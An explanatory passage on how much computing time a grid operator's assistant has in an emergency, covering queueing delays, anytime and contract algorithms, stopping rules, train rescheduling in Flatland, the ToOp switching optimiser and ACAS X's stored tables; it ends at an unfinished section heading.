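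In a 20-minute window, the slowest answers matter more than the average, so the assistant should answer nearly all requests, for example 99%, within its four minutes. If 5% of answers take longer, an operator who consults the assistant ten times during an emergency has about a 40% chance of getting at least one late answer.

Slow answers are also more likely when the grid is in trouble, because more load flow calculations fail to converge. Anderson and colleagues write that in most such cases the operator immediately calls an engineer, and that call can easily use up the four minutes.

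Dividing the work among many processors shortens the typical calculation but makes it more vulnerable to delays. An N-1 check spread over 80 cores is complete only when the slowest core has finished. If each core has a 1% chance of a delay, the chance that at least one of them holds up the result is

1 − 0.99⁸⁰ = 55%.

Then there are the other users. On a quiet day an operator may have the assistant to himself, but in an emergency several control rooms, their engineers and neighbouring companies may all send it requests. Queueing theory has a simple formula for one computer that handles requests in order, if they arrive at random and vary randomly in length:

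average latency = average computing time / (1 − fraction of time the computer is busy)

If a request needs one minute of computing on average and the computer is busy 20% of the time, an answer takes 1.25 minutes on average, and about 4% of answers take longer than four minutes. When the computer is busy 90% of the time, the average rises to ten minutes, and 67% of answers take longer than four. A grid company that tested its assistant only on quiet days would therefore underestimate the delays in an emergency. Those delays could be even longer than these figures suggest, because a fault prompts many people to send requests at once. With assistants built on language models, response time also varies with the length of the answer.

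A company can avoid the queue by reserving a computer for the control room that has to act, though the computer will then sit idle for most of the year. Even then, the operator may have to attend to other things. The NRC tells analysts to allow a longer delay when a fire causes false alarms or forces a crew to follow several procedures at once. If an emergency on the grid increases detection time from one minute to two and review time from five to six, the time left for computing falls from four minutes to two. On a shared computer that is busy 90% of the time, 82% of answers would arrive too late.

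## When should the computer stop searching and answer?

In the 20-minute example, the computer has at most four minutes, but it can answer sooner. If the search finds a good remedy in the first minute, three more minutes may improve it only slightly while the line keeps heating up. Computer scientists worked out most of the theory of when to stop searching in the late 1980s and the 1990s, with robots and medical systems in mind.

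### Answers that improve with time

In *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, Dean and Boddy (1988) imagined a robot beside a conveyor belt. Objects appear from behind a partition at irregular intervals, and the robot has to classify each one before it reaches the end of the belt. The longer the robot analyses an object's image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly. But the time available changes with the speed of the belt and the number of objects, so a program with a fixed running time would sometimes be too slow and sometimes leave time unused.

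"An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning" (Dean and Boddy, 1988) proposed a kind of program called an anytime algorithm. Someone can stop it at any moment and get an answer, and the answer tends to be better the longer the program has run.

Whether a search for remedial actions has this property can depend on something as simple as the order of the work. Take the earlier case of 1,000 candidate actions and 500 possible failures, and stop the program halfway. If it has been testing one candidate after another, it has fully checked 500 of them, and the operator can use the best. If it has been testing every candidate against one failure after another, it has checked all 1,000 against only half the failures, and none is ready to recommend. (That order does weed out bad candidates early, so it may still suit a first screening.)

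A performance profile is a curve of answer quality against computing time. A simple one is

quality = 1 − e^(−t/τ)

where 0 means no usable answer and 1 means the best possible action. With τ = 2 minutes, quality is 0.39 after one minute, 0.63 after two, 0.78 after three and 0.86 after four. Each minute closes the same share of the remaining gap, so each adds less than the one before. Some programs have a very different profile, with no answer at all until they finish. Dean and Boddy thought such programs acceptable where the time available hardly varies and few other problems compete for the computer.

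### The stopping rule

Suppose each minute of delay costs 0.05 on the same scale. If the best action is worth €20,000, that is €1,000 a minute. The computer should maximise

1 − e^(−t/τ) − 0.05t

Another moment of computing raises quality at the rate (1/τ)e^(−t/τ), which keeps falling, while the cost of delay stays at 0.05 a minute. The best time to stop is when the two are equal:

(1/τ)e^(−t/τ) = 0.05, so t = τ ln(1/(0.05τ)) = 2 ln 10 = 4.6 minutes

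Quality is then 0.90, or 0.67 after subtracting the penalty for delay. The exact stopping time matters little, since stopping at 3.5 minutes or at 6 still gives 0.65. If the penalty is 0.5 a minute or more, the best computing time is zero, and the operator should use whatever action is already available.

A hard deadline changes when the computer should stop. If an answer keeps its full value until minute 3 and is worthless after that, the computer should search for all three minutes and give an answer of quality 0.78. If each minute of waiting also lowers the answer's value by 0.05, it should stop at the deadline or at 4.6 minutes, whichever comes first.

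Often nobody knows when the window will close. Suppose it closes at random at a rate h of 0.1 per minute, so that it lasts ten minutes on average, and a late answer is worth nothing. There is no separate cost of delay this time. The chance that the window is still open at time t is e^(−ht), so the computer should maximise

(1 − e^(−t/τ)) × e^(−ht)

At the best stopping time, the gain from another moment of computing equals the risk of losing the quality already reached:

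(1/τ)e^(−t/τ) = h(1 − e^(−t/τ)), so t = τ ln(1 + 1/(hτ)) = 2 ln 6 = 3.6 minutes

The computer should stop after just over a third of the average ten-minute window, when the quality of its answer is 0.83. If it worked for the full ten minutes, quality would reach 0.99, but the answer would have only a 37% chance of being in time.

An anytime algorithm helps when somebody can call for the answer while there is still time to act, but it does not remove this risk. If the line disconnects without warning, the best answer so far is useless. The assistant could keep its current best answer on the screen, but then the operator faces the same problem of deciding when to stop waiting.

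The formula also works when changes in the grid can make the advice wrong, with h as the rate at which this happens. Dean and Boddy discussed a related problem, in which a robot collects sensor data once and then has to extrapolate from readings that get older as it computes.

They also gave a simpler rule for cases where only the total time matters. The computer should stop when another minute of computing saves less than a minute of acting. For a crew that has to drive to several substations, spending two minutes computing the route is worthwhile if it shortens the drive by ten minutes, but not if it shortens it by one.

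### Rougher methods for shorter windows

Horvitz (1987) had already described a more general version of the rule in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*. In that version, an expert chooses how to discount the value of an answer over time, and e^(−ht) is one possible discount.

His example is a computer in an intensive-care unit that has to decide whether to give a costly treatment to a patient with breathing trouble. It can estimate the probability of the suspected condition by random sampling, which is slow but eventually precise, or with a simplified model, which gives better estimates early on but worse ones later. While the patient can wait, sampling is more useful. When the patient's oxygen supply becomes critical, the simplified model is. If blood pressure suddenly collapses, a stored rule that needs hardly any computing may be more useful than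 either.

Horvitz drew these curves without numbers. The table below applies the formula for a window that closes at a random time to three invented methods for a power grid. The thorough search uses AC load flows and follows the curve above. The rough search uses DC load flows and improves four times as fast, but never exceeds quality 0.6. The prepared action is ready at once and has quality 0.2. Each search stops at its own best time.

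| Average window | Thorough search | Rough search | Prepared action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | **0.58** | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| 2 minutes | 0.25 | **0.32** | 0.20 |
| 30 seconds | 0.08 | 0.15 | **0.20** |

So when there is less time, the assistant may need to switch to a different method rather than stop the same one earlier. In the last row, an assistant that always runs its most accurate method, and stops it earlier in an emergency, would get less than half the available value.

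### What is the next calculation worth?

A performance profile describes the search as a whole, while the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald asked whether each individual calculation is worth the time it takes. *Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999), which summarizes a chapter of their book *Do the Right Thing*, lists two kinds of calculation to avoid: those whose benefit doesn't justify the time they take, and those that cannot make a difference.

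Suppose the assistant's best remedy so far costs €4,000. Another option seems to cost €5,000, but there is a 10% chance that a one-minute simulation would show its true cost to be €2,000. The simulation is worth

0.1 × (4,000 − 2,000) = €200

on average, because nine times out of ten the operator would choose the same remedy as before. The assistant should run it only if a minute of delay costs less than €200. If some other option cannot possibly cost less than €4,500, simulating it is worth nothing, however uncertain its exact cost.

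Valuing calculations one at a time is a problem for grids because a remedy may need two substation splits that only work together. A program that looked only one step ahead would assign no value to testing either split and might stop before finding the remedy.

### Sharing the computer, and computing while acting

An emergency may involve more than one overload. Dean and Boddy showed that if every problem has diminishing returns, the computer should always work on the one that would gain the most from the next moment of computation. Suppose two overloads share one computer for four minutes, both with τ = 2 minutes, but one matters three times as much. The computer should spend 2.2 minutes on the important overload alone and then divide the rest equally, for totals of 3.1 and 0.9 minutes. The combined quality, counting the important overload three times, is 2.73 out of 4. Spending all the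 time on the important overload would give 2.59, and an equal split would give 2.53. If the deadlines differ, the method allocates time backwards from the last one.

Within a single search, the assistant can similarly divide its four minutes between finding candidates with quick DC load flows and checking them with AC load flows. Time spent finding candidates is wasted if no time is left to check them. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys ways to control systems built from several anytime algorithms.

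A computer can also plan while it acts. *Solving Time-Dependent Planning Problems* (Boddy and Dean, 1989) describes a simulated robot courier that delivers parcels on a map where obstacles block a fifth of the locations. The courier travels about 1.07 times the direct distance if it has planned a path, but otherwise it has to work around obstacles as it meets them, and the trip takes about three times as long as a direct one. It must stand still to plan its first path, but it can plan the later ones while it travels, without adding any time.

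A grid operator can similarly relieve line B partly at first, while the assistant looks for the rest of the solution, but this first step must not rule out the best second step.

### Methods that need to know their running time

A contract algorithm receives its running time at the start and plans its work to fit. If interrupted early, it may return nothing meaningful. The grid program that tests all candidates against one failure after another becomes a contract algorithm if it first limits the candidates to the number it can finish testing in the time allowed. López-Ortiz, Angelopoulos and Hamel (2014), in *Optimal Scheduling of Contract Algorithms for Anytime Problem-Solving*, note that contract algorithms tend to be simpler to build and that guarantees about them are easier to prove.

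When the computer's share of the time is fixed in advance, a contract algorithm is a natural choice because the assistant can give it the full four minutes. The problem is harder when the operator may ask for an answer at any moment.

There is a general way around it. The assistant runs the contract algorithm for 1 second, then from scratch for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on, and always keeps the answer from the longest run it has finished. Counting from zero, run k lasts 2^k seconds and finishes at

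1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^k = 2^(k+1) − 1 seconds

Suppose the operator interrupts at time T, when run k is the longest finished. Run k + 1 is still going, so T must be earlier than its finishing time:

T < 2^(k+2) − 1 < 4 × 2^k

The answer therefore comes from a run that lasted more than a quarter of T. If T were known in advance, the assistant could use all of it for one run, so a computer four times as fast would be enough to make up for not knowing the deadline. The proof assumes that a longer run never gives a worse answer and that the interruption comes after the first run has finished.

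Doubling the length of each run is the best growth rate. If each run is b times as long as the last, the worst-case factor approaches b²/(b − 1), which is 4.5 when b is 1.5 or 3 and reaches its minimum of 4 when b is 2. López-Ortiz and colleagues recount that Russell and Zilberstein established the fourfold bound in 1991, and that Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing proved in 2003 that no schedule on a single processor can beat it. With four processors, each running its own contracts, the best possible factor falls to about 1.9, still measured against one processor that knows the deadline.

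If the operator interrupts after 240 seconds, the 128-second run still needs 15 seconds to finish, so the assistant has to use the answer from the 64-second run. That answer has quality 0.41 on the curve with τ = 2 minutes, compared with 0.86 for a single 240-second run.

Even a rough idea of the deadline helps. If the assistant expects the interruption at 240 seconds, it can shift the schedule so that a 120-second run finishes exactly then. That reduces the loss from a factor of four to two. In *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice*, Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues (2024) describe this as the best possible for any schedule that keeps the fourfold guarantee when the prediction is wrong. But a small error in the prediction can erase the gain. If the operator asks at 239 seconds, the 120-second run is unfinished, and the assistant must use the result of the 60-second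 one.

Aiming to finish slightly before the predicted time is safer. A run of 115 seconds that finishes at 230 seconds is almost as good if the prediction is right, and its answer is also available if the operator asks up to ten seconds early. Angelopoulos and colleagues also studied predictions that assign probabilities to different interruption times. They showed that there is always a schedule that keeps the average loss to a factor of about 2.77 while still preserving the fourfold guarantee.

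### Rescheduling trains against the clock

When a train breaks down on a busy line, the dispatcher has to decide which of the others go first, which wait and which take another route. Ten trains sharing a single track can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, even without rerouting. According to *Standardized feature extraction from pairwise conflicts applied to the train rescheduling problem* (2022), the general problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly.

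Flatland is a simplified railway simulator for research on this problem. Trains move from cell to cell on a grid of tracks, cannot reverse, and break down at random for 20 to 50 time steps. The Swiss, German and French railways sponsored a competition on it (*Flatland Competition 2020*, 2021). *Scalable Rail Planning and Replanning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes the winning entry.

In the competition's first round, programs had up to 300 seconds to plan before the trains started and up to 5 seconds at each step after that. Li and colleagues began with a method that finds the best possible plan, but it struggled with a few dozen trains. They replaced it with a faster one that plans one train at a time, avoiding the paths already planned. This method finished every case well within the limit, but its plans were far from optimal.

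The program uses the remaining time to improve the plan. It picks five trains, for instance a badly delayed one and four that stand in its way, plans new paths for them, and keeps the new paths if the sum of all arrival times falls. Then it picks another five. It always has a complete plan, so it can be stopped at any moment, which makes it an anytime algorithm. It improved the plan in 312 of 400 cases, by 12.4% on average.

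The program has much less time when a train stops unexpectedly. It keeps the other trains in their planned order at every point on the track, which takes little computing and prevents any two trains from blocking each other permanently, but makes some trains wait unnecessarily. So the program spends up to three of its five seconds looking for new paths for the affected trains. This reduced the sum of arrival times in 261 cases, by an average of 19.9%.

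The competition's second round was nearly a direct test of the stopping rule. Programs had eight hours to collect points from an endless series of ever larger cases, so time spent improving one plan left less for the next case. Li and colleagues measured how much plans improved with computing time for each problem size, then used these performance profiles to choose how long to search. They settled on between 5 and 1,230 rounds of improvement for cases with 3 to 556 trains, and none for larger ones.

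On the team's own test server, the improvement search took 799 seconds of the eight hours. The program solved one case fewer but gained 0.7 points overall, in a contest the team won by 1.2 points with a final score of 297.5. A good stopping rule thus helped, but methods that reached the same quality sooner helped more. A quicker way to find the path of a single train added 4.6 points. Letting the first trains leave before the program had planned the last ones, much as the courier plans while it travels, added another 3.3. In the largest case, planning the last of 3,256 trains would otherwise have taken more than 34 seconds.

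The best neural network that learned by trial and error took eight hours to reach a score that the winning program passed in 15 minutes. Li and colleagues suspect that these networks had trouble predicting deadlocks, where trains facing each other on a single track block it permanently. *Multi-Agent Path Finding via Tree LSTM* (2022) reports a network that scored four times as high as the best earlier network on a later version of Flatland, but it was still slower than the optimisation methods and produced worse plans.

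Flatland leaves out much of a real railway. In the 2020 version, every train ran at the same speed and occupied one cell. Even so, *Flatland-RL* (2020) reports that the Swiss railway successfully adapted some of the best methods from the 2019 competition to its own scheduling and data models.

### When nobody knows the curve

Li and colleagues could measure their performance profiles because they could use a known rule to generate as many similar test cases as they liked. Boddy and Dean likewise measured theirs on random maps. A grid company can measure profiles for its grid search in the same way, but the emergency that matters most may be unlike any case in the sample.

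A wrong curve does not always lead to a much worse stopping time. Suppose the company believes that τ is 2 minutes, but in this emergency it is 4. With a delay cost of 0.05 a minute, the assistant stops after 4.6 minutes as before. This gives a net value of 0.45, close to the 0.48 it would have achieved by stopping at the ideal time of 6.4 minutes. But the answer's quality is only 0.68, much poorer than the 0.90 the operator was relying on.

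Average progress across many searches can also mislead about when to stop a single search. A search that needs two particular substation splits may show no progress for minutes and then solve the problem in one step. If half of all such searches have succeeded after three minutes, the average is 0.5, although each search has either solved the problem or made no progress. A search that has succeeded should stop immediately, regardless of the average.

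The assistant can monitor its own progress instead of relying on an average. *Monitoring the progress of anytime problem-solving* (1996) presents a technique for this that accounts for how much the algorithm's performance varies and how well the monitor can judge the current answer. That judgement is often hard in a grid search, because the cost of the best remedy found so far is known, but usually not whether a much cheaper one exists.

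Monitoring also takes time. If the assistant spends one second in every ten deciding whether to continue, a four-minute search loses 24 seconds, and quality at the end drops from 0.86 to 0.83. A more careful decision would take longer still, and the assistant would then need a rule for how long to spend on that decision. Horvitz recognised that this could continue indefinitely and concluded that designers have to set a fixed limit on such reasoning. Language models that control their own thinking time face the same problem. Li and colleagues avoided the problem by calculating the length of each search before the competition run, so their program only had to look it up during the run.

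## What can a search find in fifteen minutes?

Like the winning rail team, Westerbeck and colleagues measured how quickly their plans improve with computing time. Their 2026 tests used two real European grids and a program that searches for switching actions to relieve overloaded lines. The program is part of ToOp, open-source software from Elia Group, and planners at two European grid companies are evaluating it. It helps them prepare the next day's operation and is not meant for live emergencies.

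### The planners' time limit

The auction for the next day's electricity accounts for the limits on trade between market zones but not for the limits of the lines inside each zone. Germany and Luxembourg form a single zone, so northern wind farms can sell power to southern factories even if the lines between them can't carry it. Afterwards, the grid companies look for topology actions to relieve the overloads, then plan redispatch for whatever overload remains.

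The switching plan has to be ready before the main redispatch planning begins. In Germany, planners spend about 45 minutes preparing the switching plan by hand. In Belgium, they try to finish in under 30. Planners need time to review a computer's proposals and run further studies, so Westerbeck and colleagues limited the whole computer run to 15 minutes. That leaves planners 30 minutes in Germany and less than 15 in Belgium.

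A switching plan that removes only half the overload is still useful because redispatch follows. For line B after the lightning, a partial remedy would only provide more time.

### Where the minutes go

A typical run on the larger of the two grids breaks down like this:

| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Importing the grid model | 7 |
| Starting the optimiser and displaying results | 2 |
| AC checks | 5 |
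| DC search, at the same time as the AC checks | (3) |
| **Total** | **14** |

The program spends half the time importing the grid model, which arrives as more than 50 separate files that it has to read and combine. It then lists every action worth trying. For each substation, it includes the ways of dividing the lines, generators and loads between two busbars. A substation with 20 such connections allows up to 2¹⁹, or about 524,000, arrangements. The program drops those that are electrically identical to others, those that the real switches cannot produce, and those that would leave part of the grid cut off, either at once or after a single failure. On the larger grid, this leaves the 168,596 arrangements and 318 lines mentioned earlier.

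The search can combine at most three substation splits with two disconnected lines, which still allows about 10¹⁹ combinations. LF Energy (2024), which hosts open-source software for grid companies, estimated 10¹²⁰ combinations for a whole grid without such a limit. Limiting the number of actions may preserve most of the benefit. In a test case in *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), switching off 42 lines cut generation costs by 18.68%, and switching off five cut them by 13%. Taking fewer actions also keeps the grid closer to the fully connected state that operators know best.

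### How the search works

The search imitates evolution. Each candidate plan has five slots, three for substation splits and two for disconnected lines, and any slot can be empty. The program starts from the current grid, with all five slots empty. It makes new candidates by randomly filling, emptying or changing a slot, or by mixing the slots of two existing candidates.

Next, it runs DC load flows for each new candidate, one for the intact grid and one for every failure on the list. For each line, it subtracts the line's limit from the worst flow after any failure, then adds up the overloads in MW. It adds 50 points for each line that a failure would overload and 200 for each line that is overloaded even without a failure. Lower scores are better. A plan that leaves two lines 100 MW and 60 MW over their limits after a failure scores 160 + 2 × 50 = 260 penalty points.

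The program then sorts the candidate plans into 552 cells by how many substations they split, how many lines they disconnect and how many connections they move to another busbar. Each candidate competes only with others in its cell. A plan that disconnects one line can therefore survive even if a plan with five actions scores better, which lets the planner choose between them later.

The cells also help the program find remedies whose parts only work together. A split that makes the problem slightly worse on its own can stay in its cell until the program happens to combine it with another change that makes it useful. Donkiewicz and colleagues found the best two-switch plan for each of 107 artificial grids. In 28 of them, at least one of the two switches would have raised costs if used alone.

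### Why the DC load flows are so fast

The program prepares a table showing how much power flows on each line for each megawatt fed in at each node. It can then use the table to work out the effects of a failure without solving the grid's equations again.

Take the loss of line A, which carried 900 MW. Suppose that if someone fed 1 MW into A's northern end and took it out at the southern end, 0.5 MW would flow over A itself and 0.2 MW over B. Now imagine that A is still in service and that someone feeds in x megawatts this way. If A carries exactly x, it takes nothing from the rest of the grid, which then behaves as though A were gone:

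900 + 0.5x = x, so x = 1,800 MW

B gains 0.2 × 1,800 = 360 MW and reaches 1,360 MW, as before. In general, the share of A's flow that moves to B is 0.2 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4, the factor used in the first example.

When a plan splits a substation, a similar correction updates the whole table. According to Donkiewicz and colleagues, the work needed to solve the equations from scratch grows roughly with the cube of the number of nodes, while the work needed to update an existing solution grows with the square.

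The 2025 benchmark by Westerbeck and colleagues shows how much of the speed comes from this method and how much from the hardware. On the same 96 processor cores, the common open-source program ran 2,000 load flows a second and the new method ran 790,000, about 400 times as many. The graphics processor increased that another 60 times, to 48 million a second.

The optimiser doesn't reach that rate. On the larger grid it evaluated 768,064 candidates in three minutes, or about 4,300 a second. The 2026 paper's introduction gives the rate as tens of thousands a second and its conclusion as thousands, and only the second fits the measurement. With 752 failures per candidate, 4,300 candidates a second means about 3.2 million load flows a second, a fifteenth of the benchmark rate. The two rates are not directly comparable, partly because the benchmark tried 100 arrangements of generators and loads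 for every arrangement of lines, and these extra arrangements need little calculation. But the lower rate is probably the better guide for planning. At that rate, testing every combination of three out of 1,000 actions would take about seven hours instead of the 29 minutes estimated earlier.

Inspenet's press report *50Hertz presents its ToOp software as open source* gives a still higher figure of a billion load flows a second across the European grid. The benchmark passed a billion only with eight graphics processors on two smaller test grids. On Elia Group's own grid, eight processors reached 371 million.

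### What it found, and how soon

The program tested only about one in 50 trillion possible combinations on the larger grid, yet it found plans that removed most of the overload. The table shows the overload remaining after the AC check, summed over all lines as in the score but without the extra points.

| Plan | Larger grid | Smaller grid |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 1,269 MW | 2,637 MW |
| One line disconnected | None passed | 1,416 MW |
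| Two lines disconnected | None passed | 918 MW |
| Two substations split | 163 MW | 2,182 MW |
| One split, two lines disconnected | 160 MW | 909 MW |
| Two splits, two lines disconnected | 160 MW | 905 MW |

On the larger grid, six different mixes of splits and disconnections all ended at 160 MW. With so many equally good plans, a random search doesn't need to find any particular one. The repeated result also suggests, but doesn't prove, that switching cannot remove the last 160 MW.

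On the smaller grid, disconnecting one line achieves 70% of the best reduction, and disconnecting a second achieves nearly all the rest. The two splits in the last row gain only another 13 MW, barely more than a typical forecast error. Westerbeck and colleagues expect that planners would choose the simpler plan.

These gains came early in the search. The first 64 candidates brought no improvement on either grid, but the scores improved considerably within the first 10,000. The program needs 13 seconds to compile its code and then two or three seconds to get through 10,000 candidates. After the first 10,000 candidates, the best score on the larger grid hardly changed. On the smaller grid it kept improving until candidate 180,224 of 512,128, a little over a minute into the search. Westerbeck and colleagues describe both searches as stagnating after about a quarter of the running time, although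 their own count for the smaller grid comes to 35%.

A stopping rule like the one described earlier would have ended both searches well before three minutes, unless it gave weight to improvements in the other cells. But the results would not have arrived any sooner, because the AC checks take five minutes anyway. The measured curve also shows only the DC score. To decide when to stop waiting, a planner would need the curve for the best plan that has passed an AC check, which must rise later.

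Each result comes from a single hour of a past day, and Westerbeck and colleagues warn that other hours on the same grids give vastly different results. Two cases are too few to estimate a typical saving. A company that wanted plans for all 24 hours of the next day would need 24 runs. The AC checks alone would take two hours on one machine, so the company would need to run several machines in parallel to finish within the planners' 45 minutes.

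### Five out of six candidates fail the AC check

Before the program shows a plan, it repeats the analysis with AC load flows. It cannot do this for every candidate, because at 10 milliseconds per load flow, checking all 768,064 candidates against 752 failures would take 67 days on one core, or 20 hours on 80.

The program therefore skips a candidate if it has already checked a very similar one, if a simpler plan scores about as well, or if the improvement is too small. It first tests each remaining candidate against the 20 failures that looked worst in the DC calculation. If the overloads have grown or too many load flows fail to reach a solution, it rejects the candidate. Otherwise, it tests the candidate against the full list of failures.

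On the smaller grid, only 16.9% of the checked candidates passed. There were 133 accepted plans. If both figures come from the same run, the program checked about 790 candidates, or 0.15% of those it had searched.

About a quarter failed because the AC results showed more overload or more overloaded lines than with no switching, although the DC calculation had shown an improvement for every one of them. Many others failed because the AC load flow did not converge. Westerbeck and colleagues suspect that the voltage would collapse in many of these cases, since the lines were already heavily loaded and changes to the grid's layout can strongly affect voltage.

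Errors of up to 10% in the DC load flow can spoil five plans out of six because a search that picks the best scores out of half a million also tends to pick plans whose DC errors make them look better than they are. If 1,000 plans were equally good, the one with the best DC score would be the one whose error raised its score the most. More searching can therefore raise the best DC score without producing a better plan.

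*Voltage-Sensitive Distribution Factors for Contingency Analysis and Topology Optimization* (Titz, Witthaut and colleagues, 2025) proposes a linear method that includes voltage. It starts from a full AC solution of the grid before switching and assumes that small changes around that state are proportional. In one example, splitting a substation lowers the voltage at one busbar from 225 to 198 kilovolts. The method predicts 201 kilovolts, whereas an ordinary DC load flow would miss the drop. The method is least accurate when voltages leave their permitted range, which is when accuracy matters most, but it usually still detects the violation.

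On test grids of about 1,400 to 2,900 nodes, the method ran 1.5 to 3.9 million load flows a second on a graphics processor. A full AC solver ran 66 to 176 a second on one processor core, so even 80 cores would be nearly 300 times slower. Westerbeck and colleagues name the faster method as one way to reduce the number of rejected plans. Another is to feed the AC results back into the DC search so that it stops generating the kinds of plan that keep failing.

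### A faster search would not help

If the DC search took no time at all, the run would still last about 14 minutes. Importing and checking set its length.

Most of the import could be done before the auction, when the layout of the grid is already known. Only the output of the power plants and the loads depend on the auction's results. If a company did all of this work in advance, it could have its plans in seven minutes. Or it could still take 14 minutes but spend 12 of them on AC checks instead of five, and so check more than twice as many candidates.

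The checks also waste time. Testing a candidate against 20 failures takes almost as long as testing it against the full list of nearly 800, because the software runs such small jobs on a single core and takes a fixed amount of time to copy data. These short tests use 37% of the AC stage, or nearly two of its five minutes. Checking several candidates at once, each on its own core, would recover some of that time.

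### What the planner still has to check

A plan that passes the AC check may still be unsafe. The check, like the usual N-1 check, cannot show whether generators would stay in step during the seconds after a failure. The program also does not calculate short-circuit currents, which change when a coupler opens and must stay within what the circuit breakers can interrupt. It leaves out the failure of a whole busbar on the larger grid, and on the smaller one it only penalizes plans that make such failures worse than before.

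Westerbeck and colleagues leave these studies to the planners, so the 14 minutes do not include all the calculations a safe plan requires. The planners have to do the rest in the remaining time, which is 30 minutes in Germany and a quarter of an hour in Belgium. *InnOpTEM*, the 2026 final report of a research project with the four German transmission companies, similarly concluded that with four other optimisation methods, operators would still have to carry out extensive checks for busbar faults, short-circuit currents and power that shifts into lower-voltage grids.

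The program also leaves out some useful remedies, such as cancelling planned maintenance and adjusting phase-shifting transformers, which push power from one route to another. Elia Group plans to add transformer adjustments to the program.

### Would an exact method do better?

An evolutionary search can report the best plan it has found but, unlike an exact optimisation method, cannot determine how much better the best possible plan would be. Within the InnOpTEM project, Donkiewicz and colleagues developed an exact method that chooses switching and redispatch together.

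Their method uses a main problem to propose switch positions and power plant outputs, and a separate small problem for each failure to test the proposal. If a test finds an overload, it adds an inequality to the main problem that rules out that proposal and many similar ones, or raises their cost. The main problem also provides a lower bound on the cost of any plan. If a planner stops the program when the best plan so far costs €4,000 and the bound is €3,900, the planner knows that further searching could have saved at most €100. The bound holds only for the DC model, so even a plan proven optimal needs an AC check.

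The method takes longer to run. Donkiewicz and colleagues tested an earlier version on 71 past days in the German grid, hour by hour, allowing up to five line openings and no substation splits. It found a workable plan for every hour within a five-hour time limit. The median run used about 34 minutes of processor time, summed over all cores, so the actual wait may have been shorter. Simulated redispatch was about 7% lower than without switching optimisation. This does not show a saving over what the operators actually did, since they also switch lines.

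Other exact methods have performed worse. *Scalable Iterative Algorithm for Solving Optimal Transmission Switching with De-energization* (2025) studies a version of the problem in which some failures may leave part of the grid without power. Commercial solvers struggled to find any workable plan on grids of up to 300 nodes, while an approximate method usually found a good one within seconds.

Neither Westerbeck and colleagues nor Donkiewicz and colleagues tested the two approaches on the same case, but the exact method has found remedies that the evolutionary search would miss. In one forecast hour, the two most heavily loaded circuits would have reached 132% and 130% of their limits after a failure. The best plan split a substation into three parts, which brought them down to 107% and 110%. Combined with redispatch, it cost 20.4% less in simulation than redispatch alone. ToOp would miss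 this plan because its list of actions contains only splits into two. In another case, the best plan moved an overload to a region where redispatch was cheaper, without reducing it, and a score based on megawatts of overload would not reflect that benefit.

Operators considered seven of the exact method's plans plausible, and all seven passed an AC check. The researchers had selected these seven for discussion, so the result doesn't show that the method is more reliable than one with a pass rate of 16.9%. The redispatch in these plans may also have helped them pass by taking load off the lines. Westerbeck and colleagues suggest that adding redispatch to their search could reduce the number of load flows that fail to converge.

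A company can combine the two approaches. On 130 artificial grids, Donkiewicz and colleagues first ran a quick approximate search, then gave its best plan to the exact method as a starting point. When two or more switching actions were allowed, the combination found the best known plan more often than either method alone. Allowing a fifth action led to a better plan on 37 of the grids, and on 31 of those the improvement came within ten minutes.

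## Can the computing be done before the emergency?

The planners' program takes about 14 minutes, while line B leaves the computer about 80 seconds. But much of the work can be done before the lightning strikes. A company can calculate answers in advance and store them, train a neural network to propose actions, or train one to stand in for a slow simulator. Each approach does hours or days of computing before anyone needs the result, but somebody has to guess what the emergency will look like.

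### A table of answers in the cockpit

Aviation has gone furthest in using stored answers. TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system aboard airliners, follows a long list of hand-written rules. It projects both aircraft forward in straight lines, allows five seconds for the pilot to react, and picks the mildest manoeuvre that gives enough separation. Its successor, ACAS X, uses a table that lists a penalty for each possible advisory, such as "climb" or no advisory, in every situation the designers included. The system picks the option with the lowest penalty.

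In the airliner version, five numbers describe a situation: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they come too close horizontally, and the advisory already in force (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*). Each number can take only a limited set of values, which keeps the table finite.

The costs come from dynamic programming, a method that starts at the moment of a possible collision and works backwards. A near collision costs a great deal. An advisory costs a little, because needless alarms distract pilots, and reversing an advisory costs extra. For a situation s and an advisory a, the program calculates

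cost(s, a) = cost of the advisory + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × lowest cost in s′

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that s turns into s′ in the next time step.

Suppose a collision costs 1,000 and each step under an advisory costs 1. One step before the aircraft meet, they are at the same altitude. If the pilot does nothing, there is a 60% chance that they still are when they meet, so the expected cost is 600. If the pilot climbs, the chance is 10% and the cost is 101, so 101 is the lowest cost in that situation. Say the same sum for two aircraft slightly apart in altitude gives 21. The program can now take the next step back, again with both aircraft at the same altitude:

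do nothing: 0.6 × 101 + 0.4 × 21 = 69

climb: 1 + 0.1 × 101 + 0.9 × 21 = 30

The best entry is "climb", with a penalty of 30, and the program works backwards from there without ever listing whole flight paths. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) puts the number of possible paths above the number of particles in the universe, yet the calculation took about ten minutes on a single thread of a desktop computer. The table took up about 300 megabytes, and the system consults it once a second in flight.

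The system has to do slightly more than find the right row of the table, because its sensors are imperfect. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the aircraft is just below the intruder and a 30% chance that it is just above. If descending has a penalty of 10 in the first situation and 40 in the second, its average penalty is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 40 = 19. The system calculates this average for every advisory and picks the one with the lowest.

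The table sometimes differs from what experts would have written. When the intruder is at nearly the same altitude and there is still time, the best action can be to delay the alert until it is clearer which aircraft will end up higher. Kochenderfer and colleagues write that this surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

### How much safer is it?

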